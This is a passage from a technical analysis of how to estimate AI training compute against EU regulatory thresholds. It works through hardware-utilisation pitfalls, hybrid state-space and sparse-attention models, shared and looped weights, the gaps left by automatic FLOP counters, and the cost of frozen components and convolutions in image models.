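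An outsider who had only the GPU-hours would have to guess the utilisation, and would probably use the 8-bit peak because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, the figure the Commission uses in its examples, the estimate is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the hours for longer contexts and fine-tuning brings the total to 2.788 million hours and the estimate to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same hours, 51% utilisation would put the model over the threshold. The 9.9 × 10²⁴ estimate is about two and a half times the detailed count, though nothing in the calculation would look unusual.

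The error comes from combining the 8-bit peak speed with a utilisation that is typical for the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual utilisation range for large runs. With the 16-bit peak, that range produces an estimate of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, which includes the right answer. Using the 8-bit peak instead produces 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of which is too high.

Developers don't all calculate utilisation the same way. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU relative to the peak for the number format in use. Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3 although most of the training was in 8-bit, and Microsoft does the same for MAI-Base-1. To use a published MFU, readers therefore need to know which peak its author divided by.

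If a provider wants a single peak speed for mixed precision, it should average the time per operation, not the speeds. Suppose that a share f of the operations uses 8-bit numbers, with peak P₈, and the rest uses 16-bit numbers, with peak P₁₆. An operation then takes at least f/P₈ + (1 − f)/P₁₆ seconds on average, and the combined peak is

P = 1 ÷ (f/P₈ + (1 − f)/P₁₆)

DeepSeek used 8-bit precision for multiplications by most of its weights, but kept the attention operation, the router and the output table in higher precision. This makes f about 85% and the combined peak, P, about 1,725 trillion FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip delivered 385 trillion FLOP/s, including attention. That is 39% of the 16-bit peak, 22% of the combined peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak, and each percentage gives the same 385 trillion when multiplied by its own peak.

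A provider with logs can safely follow the Commission's rule and use the peak for the training precision, since it can measure utilisation against that same peak. An outsider who takes a utilisation figure from other models will usually get a more accurate estimate with the 16-bit peak, because most published figures are based on it.

The chip hours are also a weaker check on DeepSeek's token count than they seem, because DeepSeek appears to have calculated them from that count instead of taking them from a log. The total of 2,664,000 hours is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times the 180,000 hours DeepSeek gives per trillion. If DeepSeek did calculate the total this way, it includes no stoppages, unlike Meta's, and any error in the token count would cause the same percentage error in the hours.

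### Why experts lower utilisation

The experts of a large model do not fit on one chip, so the software spreads them over many. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, in every expert layer and in both the forward and backward passes. For DeepSeek-V3, sending the tokens would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek ran the two at the same time and limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It still had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for communication, and these did none of the model's arithmetic.

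Small experts also make chips less efficient. A chip is fastest when it multiplies large matrices, and dividing a layer into hundreds of experts leaves it with many small multiplications, each of which takes a fixed amount of time to start. Uneven routing also wastes time, because the other chips in the group may have to wait for the one whose expert receives the most tokens.

Microsoft's experiments separate this effect from other differences between models. Microsoft compared a design with experts in every layer, one of them shared, with the alternating design it eventually chose, in which every second layer is dense. The all-expert design needed 3% less training compute to reach the same quality but took 22% longer, so its chips performed about a fifth fewer useful operations per second. When Microsoft later went from 192 experts to 512 smaller ones and doubled the number of chips, utilisation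 fell from 22% to 16%, and engineers could raise it only to 20%.

Reflection AI's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters of which 23.4 billion are active, is a useful comparison because the company trained it mainly with 16-bit numbers, so a mismatch of precisions can't explain its low utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation as 21% in steady operation and 18% on average. The average was lower because the chips took about 50 minutes to get back close to full speed after each restart. Newer chips probably explain some of the gap to Llama's 41%, because Beam ran on Nvidia's GB300s, whose 16-bit peak is more than twice the H100's and correspondingly harder to reach.

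A typical guess about utilisation would put Beam in the wrong legal class. Reflection AI used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, which at the peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip comes to 2.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming 40% utilisation gives an estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. But actual utilisation was 18%, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that Reflection kept, which lowers the estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁴. The 6ND formula gives a similar 3.3 × 10²⁴, using active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. Reflection says that attention accounted for only about 2% of the operations, partly because tokens did not attend to other documents packed into the same sequence.

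### MAI-Base-1: adding up the stages

MAI-Base-1 is the base model for Microsoft's reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. It has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Half of its 78 layers are dense, and each of the other 39 has 512 experts and sends each token through eight of them. The model uses the same embedding table for input and output, and the active count correctly includes it once.

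Microsoft trained the model on 33.55 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives

6 × 9.62 × 10¹¹ × 3.355 × 10¹³ = 1.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP (all parameters)

6 × 3.47 × 10¹⁰ × 3.355 × 10¹³ = 6.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP (active parameters)

Counting total parameters would put the model above both the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶, but counting only active parameters puts it below both.

The training had three stages with increasingly long texts. The weights cost the same per token throughout, 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP, but attention has to be worked out for each stage. Only 13 of the 78 layers attend to the whole text. The other 65 look back at no more than 512 tokens, so their cost hardly depends on the context length. With 80 attention heads of 128 numbers each, the attention width is 10,240, and the attention term for a context of T tokens is

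6 × 13 × 10,240 × T + 12 × 65 × 10,240 × 512 FLOP per token

The first part is halved, as for Llama, but the second keeps the factor 12 because almost every token attends to a full 512 earlier tokens.

| Stage | Tokens | Context length | Chips | Attention (FLOP per token) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 | 8,192 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 6.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training 1 | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 | 8,192 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10²³ |
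| Mid-training 2 | 0.15 trillion | 262,144 | 4,096 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10²² |

The sum is 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11% more than 6ND. In the last stage, attention takes as much compute as all the active weights, but that stage contains less than 0.5% of the tokens. If Microsoft blocked attention between documents, as Reflection did, the true figure is somewhat lower.

The number of chips makes no difference to this count, but a hardware-based estimate needs the chips, hours and utilisation of each stage separately.

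Microsoft AI does not list the hours, but those for pre-training can be calculated. It reports 51 hours of overhead and a "goodput" of 90%, meaning that an ideal run would have taken 90% of the actual time. The 51 hours are the remaining 10%, so pre-training took about 510 hours, of which 459 were productive. It ran on GB200s, for which Microsoft uses a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and utilisation was about 20% of that peak.

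- 8,192 chips × 459 hours × 3,600 = 1.35 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds
- × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 3.38 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed
- × 20% = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This agrees with the 6.76 × 10²⁴ in the table. As with Llama, the MFU comes from the developer, so the match is stronger evidence for the token and hour counts than for the compute per token.

The choice of peak matters here too. Microsoft used 8-bit numbers for the forward pass and the gradients of the inputs, but 16-bit numbers for the gradients of the weights. Each of these three steps takes two of the six FLOP per parameter, so about two thirds of the operations were in 8-bit. If we ignore attention and the few parts in higher precision, the combined peak is 3.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and utilization falls from 20% to 13%. An outsider who assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak for all 510 hours would get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than five times too high.

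If utilisation stayed at 20%, the operation counts imply that the two later stages took about 61 hours and 9 hours. But utilisation probably fell, because long texts are harder to process efficiently. Beam's fell from 21% in pre-training to 14% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 8% with 512,000, partly because Reflection leaves attention out of its MFU. If the last stage of MAI-Base-1 ran at 8%, it took about 21 hours, and a provider who applied 20% to those hours would report 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10²². Using 8,192 chips instead of 4,096 in the calculation would double the reported figure. The stage is so short that both mistakes together would add only about 3% to the total, but they would matter for a developer that did much of its training on long texts.

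MAI-Base-1's training compute of 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Microsoft then used reinforcement learning to make three specialist models from MAI-Base-1, combined them into one and trained that further to produce MAI-Thinking-1. The compute for these steps is added to the base model's, so MAI-Thinking-1 would be over the threshold if they took more than about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30% of the base model's compute.

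## Nemotron 3: a hybrid of attention, state-space and expert layers

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, but Mamba-2, an operation that takes less computation, replaces attention in most of the layers that would normally use it. Nvidia did this to make the models generate text faster, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper on the family. When generating text, an attention layer stores data on every earlier token and goes through all of it for each new one, whereas a Mamba-2 layer stores a fixed amount of data however long the text becomes. Engineers call a model that mixes layer types this way a hybrid.

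The Nemotron 3 family has three sizes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 3.2 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 12.1 billion active parameters trained on the same number of tokens (1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP). All three estimates are between the EU's two thresholds.

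For Nano, 6ND underestimates training compute by about 8% at the context length used in most of its training. At a context length of a million tokens, the estimate would be too low by a factor of nine, even though only six of the 52 layers use attention.

### What a state-space layer computes

Mamba-2 is a state-space layer. It keeps a table of numbers called the state, which *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) describes as a compressed history of all previous tokens. For each token, the layer updates the state once and then reads its output from it.

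Each of Nano's Mamba-2 layers has 64 heads, and each head has a state h of 64 × 128 numbers. For every token, the layer's weights produce four things for a head: a list x of 64 numbers to store, a list B of 128 numbers that determines where in the state they go, another list C of 128 numbers for reading the state, and a single number a, between 0 and 1, by which the old contents fade. The layer then computes

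h ← a × h + x × Bᵀ

y = h × C

For each number in the state, fading the old state takes one multiplication, multiplying x by B takes another, and adding the result takes one addition. Reading the output takes a multiplication and an addition. That makes five FLOP for each of the 524,288 numbers in the state across all 64 heads, and this count does not depend on the length of the text.

Chips are bad at this calculation if they do it one token at a time, because each step has to wait for the one before and is too small to keep them busy. In training, the software therefore cuts the text into chunks. Within a chunk, it compares tokens with one another directly, much as attention does, and it passes only the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, give the cost of each matrix multiplication in this method. For H heads with states of P × N numbers, chunks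 of Q tokens, and G groups of heads that share the same B and C, their costs add up to

4HPN + 2Q × (HP + GN) FLOP per token in the forward pass

The 4HPN term covers writing to the state and reading from it, and the rest covers the comparisons within the chunk. Here N is the length of B and C, not the number of parameters. Nano has eight groups, so the total is 3.4 million FLOP with chunks of 128 tokens, or 6.5 per number in the state, and 4.7 million with chunks of 256, or nine per number. The recurrence needs only five FLOP per number, but the software does more arithmetic because it finishes sooner that way.

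Published counting rules fall in the same range. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses six FLOP per number in the forward pass. NVIDIA's documentation for a training-FLOP calculator, *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, uses seven, or 21 with the backward pass included. For Nano, that is 11 million FLOP per token per layer. Choosing five, seven or nine changes the model's total by less than 1%, so an estimator doesn't need to know the chunk length. A Mamba-2 layer also blends each token with the few just before it, but this takes so little arithmetic that *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves it out.

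### Gated DeltaNet

Other hybrids use linear attention, which also keeps a fixed-size state. Gated DeltaNet is probably the most common version now. It makes up three quarters of the attention-type layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and in the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmo Hybrid*.

Mamba-2 can only let old contents fade and add new ones on top. Gated DeltaNet can also replace a particular entry. Each token has a key k, a value v and a query q, as in ordinary attention. The layer looks up what the state S already holds under k, removes some or all of it, and writes v in its place. In Merrill and colleagues' version,

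S ← S × α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

y = S × q

where α sets how fast everything fades, β sets how much of the old entry to remove, and I is the table that leaves a list unchanged when multiplied by it. Looking up the old entry takes two FLOP per number in the state, fading takes one, writing the correction takes two and reading the output takes two, for a total of seven.

A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 × 192 numbers, for a total of about 553,000. At seven FLOP per number, times three to cover the forward and backward passes, the layer uses 11.6 million FLOP per token, nearly the same as one of Nano's Mamba-2 layers. Here too the software works in chunks, using an algorithm from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). With chunks of 64 tokens, the forward pass takes roughly 11 FLOP per number. Training then takes about 18 million FLOP per token for each layer, which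 is still small compared with the 42 billion for the model's weights.

### Comparing the cost with attention

In an attention layer, the compute used for mixing grows with the context. Nano's attention layers have 32 query heads of 128 numbers each, which gives a width of 4,096. With the halved term for causal attention, mixing at a context of T tokens takes 6 × 4,096 × T = 24,576 × T FLOP per token. As with DeepSeek-V3, the model's own width, here 2,688, would give the wrong result. The layers have only two key and value heads, which saves memory but no multiplications, because all 32 queries still have to be compared with the keys. An attention layer's mixing compute equals that of a Mamba-2 layer at a context of about 450 tokens and is 18 times as high at 8,192 tokens.

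However, the Mamba-2 layer has more weights than the attention layer (38.7 million against 23.4 million). With the compute for these weights included, a whole Mamba-2 layer uses more compute than an attention layer for contexts up to about 4,200 tokens and less for longer ones. Developers who train on short texts would save little or no compute by switching from attention to Mamba-2.

The memory saving is much larger. Merrill and colleagues calculate that an ordinary attention layer with 32 heads stores 268 million numbers for a text of 32,000 tokens, 485 times as many as one of their Gated DeltaNet layers.

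### Counting layer by layer

For a hybrid, the compute of one training stage is

C = D × (6 × active weights + mixing cost of every layer)

where D is the number of tokens in that stage and the mixing cost depends on its text length. To apply this, the estimator needs the number of layers of each type. NVIDIA gives these for Nano in its model card: 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and six attention layers. An expert layer handles each token separately and so has no mixing cost.

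The table shows Nano's costs per layer and token, in millions.

| Part | Number | Active weights | FLOP for weights | Mixing at 8,192 tokens | Mixing at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 layer | 23 | 38.7 | 232 | 11 | 11 |
| Attention layer | 6 | 23.4 | 140 | 201 | 25,770 |
| Expert layer | 23 | 80.2 | 481 | 0 | 0 |
| Output table | 1 | 352 | 2,114 | 0 | 0 |

The weight counts come from the layer sizes in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, except for the output table, whose size follows from the published totals. The active weights add up to 3.23 billion, which matches Nvidia's figure of 3.2 billion. Adding the inactive experts and the input table gives 31.6 billion, which matches the published total. Checking these sums can catch mistakes. For example, a summary in the model card lists five active experts and one shared expert, while the technical report lists six and two, and only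 the report's numbers reproduce the 3.2 billion.

Nvidia also gives an active count of 3.6 billion parameters "including embeddings". The extra 0.4 billion are in the input embedding table, and using the 3.6 billion count would overstate the computation done with weights by 11%.

Multiplying each row by its number of layers and adding the results gives 20.8 billion FLOP per token at a context of 8,192 tokens, compared with 19.4 billion for the weights alone. At a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the total is 174 billion, 89% of which comes from mixing in the six attention layers.

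For comparison, suppose the 23 Mamba-2 layers were attention layers like the other six, and the developer used the weights this saves elsewhere in the model to keep the active parameter count the same.

| Context | 6N (FLOP per token) | Nano | Same size, all attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.94 × 10¹⁰ | 2.08 × 10¹⁰ (8% more) | 2.52 × 10¹⁰ (30% more) |
| 131,072 | 1.94 × 10¹⁰ | 3.89 × 10¹⁰ (2.0 times) | 1.13 × 10¹¹ (5.8 times) |
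| 1,048,576 | 1.94 × 10¹⁰ | 1.74 × 10¹¹ (9.0 times) | 7.67 × 10¹¹ (40 times) |

The all-attention model would reach the Commission's 30% margin at an ordinary context of 8,192 tokens, and Nano would reach it at about 38,000. Both context lengths are short because Nano has few active weights. Ultra has 17 times as many, and a model of its shape could train on texts of about 160,000 tokens before 6ND was 30% too low.

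The hybrid design may also reduce the training a model needs. Merrill and colleagues compared their hybrid with Olmo 3, a similar model without Gated DeltaNet layers, and found that the hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. They count this as 49% fewer FLOP, which is about right because the two models use nearly the same compute per token. The saving in tokens was smaller, 35%, for predicting ordinary web text, and after pre-training alone the hybrid was slightly worse at code. Still, a hybrid and a transformer trained with equal compute may not be equally capable, which matters to anyone who uses compute as a measure of ability.

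### Adding up Nano's training

Nano's pre-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens throughout. To lengthen its context, Nvidia then trained it on 121 billion tokens, split between sequences of 4,096 and 524,288 tokens. Nvidia had first tried using only the long sequences, but this slightly lowered scores on short tasks. The report doesn't give the proportions, so the compute estimate for this stage is a range, with the low end assuming that all the sequences were short and the high end that all were long.

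In supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, Nvidia ran 13,000 steps with 64 sequences of 262,144 tokens per step. That is 218 billion tokens if the sequences were full. Nvidia packed about 18 million examples into these sequences, so the average example was about 12,000 tokens long. As with Llama 3.1, attention compute depends on the length of the examples, not the sequences, if the software blocks attention between examples. According to NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*, treating a pack as one long text overcounts attention "by a large factor", because the work depends on the sum of the squares of the example lengths, not the square of their sum. For 22 equal examples in a pack, the factor would be 22. Real examples vary in length, and a few long ones can dominate the sum, so the average length gives only a lower bound on attention compute.

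| Stage | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Layer by layer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 25 trillion | 4.84 × 10²³ | 5.21 × 10²³ |
| Longer context | 121 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ to 1.17 × 10²² |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 218 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 4.7 × 10²¹ to 1.27 × 10²² |
| Total | 25.3 trillion | 4.91 × 10²³ | 5.28 × 10²³ to 5.45 × 10²³ |

Training before reinforcement learning thus took 8% to 11% more compute than 6ND gives. The formula could be too low by a factor of three to five for the two later stages, but they contain just over 1% of the tokens. By either estimate, Nano is above the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and far below the one for systemic risk.

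Long contexts would change a hybrid's legal class only in an unusual training run. If a model with Ultra's shape were trained on 12 trillion tokens in texts of a million tokens each, 6ND would give 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia trained Ultra on texts of that length for only about 30 billion tokens.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces compute in another way, by limiting how many earlier tokens each token attends to. A small selector (or indexer) can pick these tokens from anywhere earlier in the text, but it has to score every earlier token to do so. In most layers of MAI-Base-1, by contrast, a token can attend only to tokens within a short, fixed window.

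The cost therefore has two parts. Attention proper is limited to the k selected tokens, and so it stops growing once the context is longer than k. The selector's cost keeps growing with the context, though from a lower level, since it has fewer or smaller heads and computes only scores, without adding up any values. With h selector heads of d numbers each, an average of T/2 earlier tokens, and three times the forward cost for both passes, the selector takes

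3 × 2 × h × d × T/2 = 3hdT FLOP per token and layer

In a layer with the same attention as DeepSeek-V3's, full attention takes 122,880 × T FLOP. If the layer instead selects 2,048 tokens using a selector with 64 heads of 128 numbers each, attention to those tokens takes 5.0 × 10⁸ FLOP and the selector takes another 24,576 × T.

| Context | Full attention (FLOP per token) | Selected tokens | Selector | Saving |
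|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 1.4 times |
| 131,072 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 4.3 times |
| 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 times |

Selecting tokens can reduce compute by at most a factor of five here, because the selector uses a fifth as much compute as full attention for every token it scores. Counting only the selected tokens would make the compute seem independent of context length and, at a million tokens, would miss 98% of the layer's mixing compute.

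NVIDIA's counter includes both parts and the selector's own weights. It halves the term for full attention but counts every pair of tokens for the selector, including pairs in which the candidate token comes later in the text and can't be selected. This doubles the selector's estimated compute. Either count is defensible, as with ordinary attention, but it is safest to use the same one for both parts. If a developer pre-trains with full attention and adds a selector later, the two stages also need different counts.

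### Weights used more than once

Counting stored weights gives far too high an estimate for models with experts, but too low an estimate for models that run the same weights several times per token. Zyphra's Zamba2, a family of hybrids from 2024, passes the text through a shared attention block at several points in a stack of Mamba-2 layers. Sharing the block saves memory but no arithmetic, because the inputs are different each time. The backward pass also goes through every use and adds the gradients together, so each use takes the full six FLOP per weight. If a block with 0.3 billion weights runs 12 times, it contributes 3.6 billion to N. Each run also has its own attention term.

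Like DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3 Ultra learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. It predicts two extra tokens, running the same small block of one attention layer and one expert layer for each. *Nemotron 3 Super*, which describes the same design, explains that sharing the block makes it work better when the finished model runs it repeatedly to draft several tokens ahead. NVIDIA's compute counter counts the block each time it runs, along with another pass through the output table.

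The report on Ultra gives the layer sizes but shows the number of layers of each type only in a figure. The counts can be inferred, because 48 Mamba-2, 48 expert and 12 attention layers add up to the published 108 and reproduce the 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters. The extra block then has about 0.94 billion active weights, including a table that merges its two inputs. If Ultra has the same vocabulary as Nano, the output table has 1.07 billion. Two runs through both the extra block and the output table come to 4.0 billion weights, in addition to the 55 billion.

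Including the extra predictions and the mixing costs, and assuming texts of 8,192 tokens, pre-training Ultra took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% more than 6ND. The extra predictions account for about three quarters of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning and lengthening the context add at most another 1%. Ultra is therefore 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the systemic-risk threshold before counting reinforcement learning and the training of more than ten specialised teacher models, some of which may count towards its cumulative total.

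The error is much larger in looped models, which send each token through the whole stack of layers several times. Suppose that a model has a billion weights, 800 million of them in a stack that runs four times, and that its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Stored weights: 6 × 1.0 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²² FLOP
- Weight uses: 6 × (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

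The first estimate is just below the threshold for general-purpose models, and the correct one is three times the threshold. If the number of loops varies during training, the estimate must use the average over the run. Some developers might also run the backward pass through only the last few loops to save memory, in which case the earlier loops use only the two FLOP of the forward pass.

### What automatic counters miss

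Developers usually do these calculations with software. Some tools, like NVIDIA's, identify the type of model, read the layer sizes from its configuration file and apply a formula. Others track the model's operations as it runs and apply a rule to each one. Both kinds calculate their figures, although the output can look like a measurement. Microsoft describes the results from the profiler in DeepSpeed, its training library, as the "number of estimated floating-point operations".

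NVIDIA's general function for expert layers assumes that each expert has three tables of weights, as in many models, unless the user changes the setting. Nemotron's experts have two, so the default would make the estimate for Nano 26% too high. A separate function for Nemotron uses the correct number, but according to an earlier version of NVIDIA's documentation, the company ignored part of the Mamba-2 calculation because the configuration file does not give the chunk length. The file also doesn't record how many times the shared block runs for Ultra's extra predictions, so the user has to get that number from the model itself, which may be hard for an outsider.

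Tools that count a model's operations as it runs have trouble with custom kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, and engineers often combine many steps into one kernel to avoid moving data back and forth. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.mamba mixer* shows that the Mamba-2 calculation runs inside a single combined kernel during training. A counter with formulas for standard multiplications and additions has none for this kernel, and may count it as zero. A programmer can fix this by supplying a formula, which then determines the kernel's count. *utils fvcore*, a file from a research model that uses an earlier kind of Mamba layer, does this for six variants of the kernel. It also sets the counter to ignore some minor operations, such as exponentials.

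The size of the error depends on which kernel the counter misses. Missing the Mamba-2 kernel would lower an estimate for Nano at 8,192 tokens by only about 1%. Attention normally runs in a custom kernel as well, and missing it would lower the estimate by 6% at 8,192 tokens but 89% at a million. On short texts, the largest error would come from missing the routed experts, which many training programs also handle with special kernels. They account for 40% of Nano's operations, so a counter that missed them would put the model's pre-training at about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the true value would be two thirds higher.

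Even a counter that includes every operation can be off by a simple factor. DeepSpeed's profiler counts only the forward pass, so its result has to be multiplied by three for training. Some tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* halves the attention term for causal models, while the company's benchmarking recipe for Llama 3.1 405B counts it in full. The function that turns a count into an MFU divides by 1,979 trillion FLOP/s by default, the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers and keeps the default will get half the real utilisation.

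## Image generators and vision-language models: several networks in one

An image generator, or a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures and video, usually consists of several networks. One may work on patches of an image, another on tokens of text and a third on pixels. Developers also often train one of them and leave the others unchanged. No single N or D describes such a model, so the estimator has to calculate the compute of each component and add up the results:

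C = k₁ × N₁ × D₁ + k₂ × N₂ × D₂ + …

For each component, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of items it processes, and k is the number of FLOP per parameter per item. In ordinary training k is six.

### Six, four or two

Freezing a component saves two of the six FLOP per parameter per token, because the gradients for its weights are no longer computed. If no component before it is being trained, freezing saves another two, because gradients no longer need to pass back through it, and only the forward pass remains.

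| Component | Forward pass | Gradient for inputs | Gradient for weights | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Frozen, with a trained component before it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Frozen, with nothing trained before it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first row has a small exception. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that the model's first layer needs no gradient for its inputs, so it takes four FLOP per parameter even when the developer trains it. This rarely matters, since the first layer is usually a tiny part of the model.

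The third row can also overestimate compute. If a frozen component's input doesn't depend on any component being trained, its output for a given image is the same every time, so a developer can run it once per image and store the result. Patel, Yuen and colleagues did this in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* for an image generator that went through its data seven times. When the outputs are stored, D for the frozen components is the number of different images, not the number of images processed in training.

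Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for every frozen parameter. Their formula is (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. "Active" must mean trained here, although the same annex also uses the word for the experts that process a token. Four FLOP is correct for a frozen language model that follows an image encoder still being trained, but it is twice the true figure for a frozen encoder at the start of the chain.

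Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The developer freezes each large table of weights W and adds two thin tables, A and B, which are the only parts that learn:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, W has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 0.13 million. Adapters usually sit in every layer from the first onwards, so gradients have to pass through nearly all the frozen weights. For this layer, that makes

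4 × 16.8 million + 6 × 0.13 million = 68 million FLOP per token

Full training would take 101 million FLOP, so LoRA saves only about a third of the compute, although it trains less than 1% of the weights. (It saves much more memory, because the optimiser keeps records only for the weights it changes.) Putting only the trained parameters into 6ND would give 0.8 million FLOP, which is 86 times too low.

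In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the training emissions of more than 5,000 public models. Their formula for adapters counts a frozen parameter as 0.2 to 0.5 of a trained one, or 1.2 to 3 FLOP per token. The low end is impossible because the forward pass alone takes 2 FLOP, and even the high end is below the 4 FLOP required when adapters are in every layer. For image models, they leave adapters out on the grounds that training them takes orders of magnitude less compute than pre-training or full fine-tuning. The comparison with pre-training is reasonable because pre-training uses far more data, but full fine-tuning on the same data takes only about 1.5 times as much compute as LoRA.

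### Why convolutions defeat 6ND

The Commission's Model B is an image diffusion model with a billion parameters. During training, software adds random noise to an image, and the model learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of such models, has three networks: an autoencoder that compresses the image, a text encoder that processes the caption, and a U-Net that predicts the noise in the compressed image. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), compression turns a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, 48 times fewer numbers than the original. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the U-Net had 860 million parameters and the text encoder had 123 million. Training updates only the U-Net at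 this stage, so k is six for the U-Net and two for the other networks.

Much of a U-Net consists of convolutions. A convolution is a small filter that slides across the image and applies the same weights at every position. With filters of K × K positions, C input channels (numbers per position) and M output channels, a layer has K² × C × M weights. On a grid of H × W positions, the forward pass takes

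2 × K² × C × M × H × W FLOP

which is two FLOP per weight per position, not per image. Take a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 320 channels in and out, on a grid of 64 × 64. It has 0.92 million weights and takes 7.5 billion FLOP. A U-Net shrinks the grid in steps and then enlarges it again, and it normally has more channels where the grid is smaller. A layer with 640 channels on a grid of 32 × 32 has four times as many weights but also takes 7.5 billion FLOP. Since the number of uses per weight differs from layer to layer, neither the number of images nor the number of positions works as D.

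A U-Net in *All are Worth Words* (2022) shows the size of the error. It has 646 million parameters and takes 135 "GFLOPs" to process an image of 256 × 256 pixels. These are almost certainly billions of multiply-adds, each of which is two FLOP, because the paper lists 133 "GFLOPs" for a transformer with 501 million parameters, and using each of those parameters once on each of the image's 256 patches takes 128 billion multiply-adds. The U-Net's forward pass would therefore take 270 billion FLOP.

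| Method | FLOP per training image |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters, with each image as one item | 3.9 × 10⁹ |
| 6 × parameters × 1,024 positions | 4.0 × 10¹² |
| 3 × FLOP in the forward pass | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |

The last figure is correct. Counting each image as one item makes the estimate 209 times too low, and counting each position as one item makes it five times too high.

The autoencoder also consists largely of convolutions and works on the full-size image, so it can take a noticeable share of the compute even though it is frozen and has few parameters.

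Denoising steps are another possible source of error. A finished model may run its U-Net 50 times to produce a picture, but during training each image normally goes through it once per pass over the data, at a randomly chosen noise level. Multiplying by 50 would make the training estimate 50 times too high. Wang and colleagues describe their method as adding up compute "across denoising steps", but their formula correctly uses a single step.

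### How much compute Model B took

The Commission avoided the problem of convolutions by using the hardware-based formula. Assuming 50% utilisation, it estimated 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP for Model B, but the estimate falls below the 10²³ threshold if utilisation is under 46%. Epoch AI suggests 40% for networks other than large language models. Its experiments with convolutional networks on single chips found utilisation of 30% to 75%, which would put Model B between 6.5 × 10²² and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

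Even the bottom of that range is probably too high. The Commission's description of Model B matches Stable Diffusion 2 base. A copy of that model's card, ATYUN's *Stable Diffusion v2-base 模型卡片*, lists the same 200,000 hours on the same type of A100 chip. If the two are the same model, other people's attempts to repeat the training provide a check on the estimate.

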